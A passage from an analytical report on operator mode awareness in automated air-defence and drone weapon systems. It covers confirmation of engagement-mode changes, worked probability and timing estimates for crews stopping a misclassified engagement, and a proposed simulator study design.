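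But the crew confirms a change of mode, not each shot. If confirming takes five seconds, it uses 2 to 3 per cent of an Al Samoud's flight time, and the crew can then engage a whole salvo without confirming again. The crew can also confirm before an attack begins. A commander who expects ballistic missiles could confirm automatic mode for that class of target and for a fixed period, and leave aircraft in semi-automatic mode. This resembles the limits that users set in the Dutch naval scheme.

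The objection still has some force in a surprise attack on a battery in semi-automatic mode, because the crew has much less time to act and would lose five seconds of it. It is also strong for a drone pilot with perhaps half a minute left. In that case the lock-on itself should count as the confirmation, and a second step would make sense only if the drone were about to attack something the pilot had not marked.

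Requiring confirmation may also fail when the crew is poorly trained, however much time it has. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Such a crew may confirm every prompt, as people do with computer warnings, and the requirement would then add delay without making the crew more aware of the mode.

### A worked example

As an illustration rather than a prediction, suppose an engagement includes five changes of engagement mode or launcher state, and an operator has a 35 per cent chance of missing each one, the middle of the Boeing researchers' range for airliners. If the misses are independent, the chance of noticing all five is 0.65⁵, or about 12 per cent.

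The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The chance of noticing every change is about 17 per cent if the operator misses 30 per cent of changes, and 8 per cent if the operator misses 40 per cent. Misses are probably not independent, because an operator who is overloaded at one change is likely to be overloaded at the next. If they were perfectly linked, so that the operator noticed either every change or none, the chance would be 65 per cent. Missing a change also matters less if a later one cancels it.

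A similar calculation applies when several people could notice the same change. If three stations each have a 35 per cent chance of missing it, independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 96 per cent, but the chance that all three notice is only 27 per cent. A crew could therefore nearly always include someone who knows the mode and still often include someone who does not. If the person who missed the change gives the orders, the others must speak up for their knowledge to help.

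Now suppose the system enters automatic mode just as it detects a friendly aircraft that it has misclassified, and will launch 60 seconds later. The crew must notice the change, understand that waiting now permits a launch, decide whether the track is hostile, and stop the engagement. The 30 seconds for deciding fall within Bertuccelli's range for identifying a target, and the other times are assumptions:

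| Step | Crew notices quickly | Crew notices late | Crew had to confirm the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change, or confirming it | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Understanding what it permits | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Deciding about the track | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Stopping the engagement | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 50 seconds | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |

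Confirmation gains only five seconds over a crew that notices quickly. It mainly helps by ruling out the late case and a case missing from the table, in which the crew never notices. That crew might identify the aircraft correctly, decline to approve a shot, and see the missile launch anyway.

The steps could overlap in practice, so a crew already checking the track would lose less time by noticing late. But if identification took 60 seconds, the top of Bertuccelli's range, none of the three crews would finish, and the only remaining protection would be to abort the missile in flight.

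### A test of mode awareness in a weapon crew

Researchers could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. They would need complete crews of serving operators in linked simulators of a battery and its battalion. The sessions should include hours of quiet watch, false and ambiguous tracks, and interruptions to the data link. The simulators would log every change of engagement mode or launcher state, providing the denominator that incident reports lack. Operators at the console would make some changes, the battalion would order others, and a condition set earlier would trigger the rest.

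At unannounced moments, the researchers would stop the simulation, blank the screens and question each person separately:

- Which engagement mode is each battery in, and what are its launchers set to do?
- If a hostile track appeared now and nobody acted, what would happen?
- What event or order would change that?

These questions cover the three parts of mode awareness, and an answer should count as correct only if all three parts match the log. Each person should also state how sure they are, because an operator who is wrong but confident will not make the checks that an unsure one can.

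The questions would teach crews to watch the mode, so the researchers should ask none in half the sessions. In those sessions, they should have the system misclassify a friendly aircraft shortly after a mode change and record whether the crew stops the engagement in time. Eye tracking could show whether the crews that failed had looked at the mode display.

Each crew should work with both the existing display and a revised one, in varied order. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in missed mode changes from 35 to 15 per cent would require about 73 changes on each display if all were independent, but changes experienced by the same crew are not. With ten changes per crew on each display and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the study would need about 20 crews. That is feasible for an army but more than most of the cockpit experiments had.

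Researchers could run a simpler version with drones. They would cut the link in a simulator and ask the pilot whether the drone is still attacking, what it is attacking, and whether he could stop it if the link returned. They would then compare his answers with the drone's log.

For air-defence crews, the sessions should also include the order from 2003. With a hostile track on the screen, the battalion would tell a battery to bring its launchers to ready, sometimes in semi-automatic mode and sometimes in automatic. Before the order takes effect, the researchers would stop the simulation and ask both the person who gave it and the crew that received it what is about to happen.
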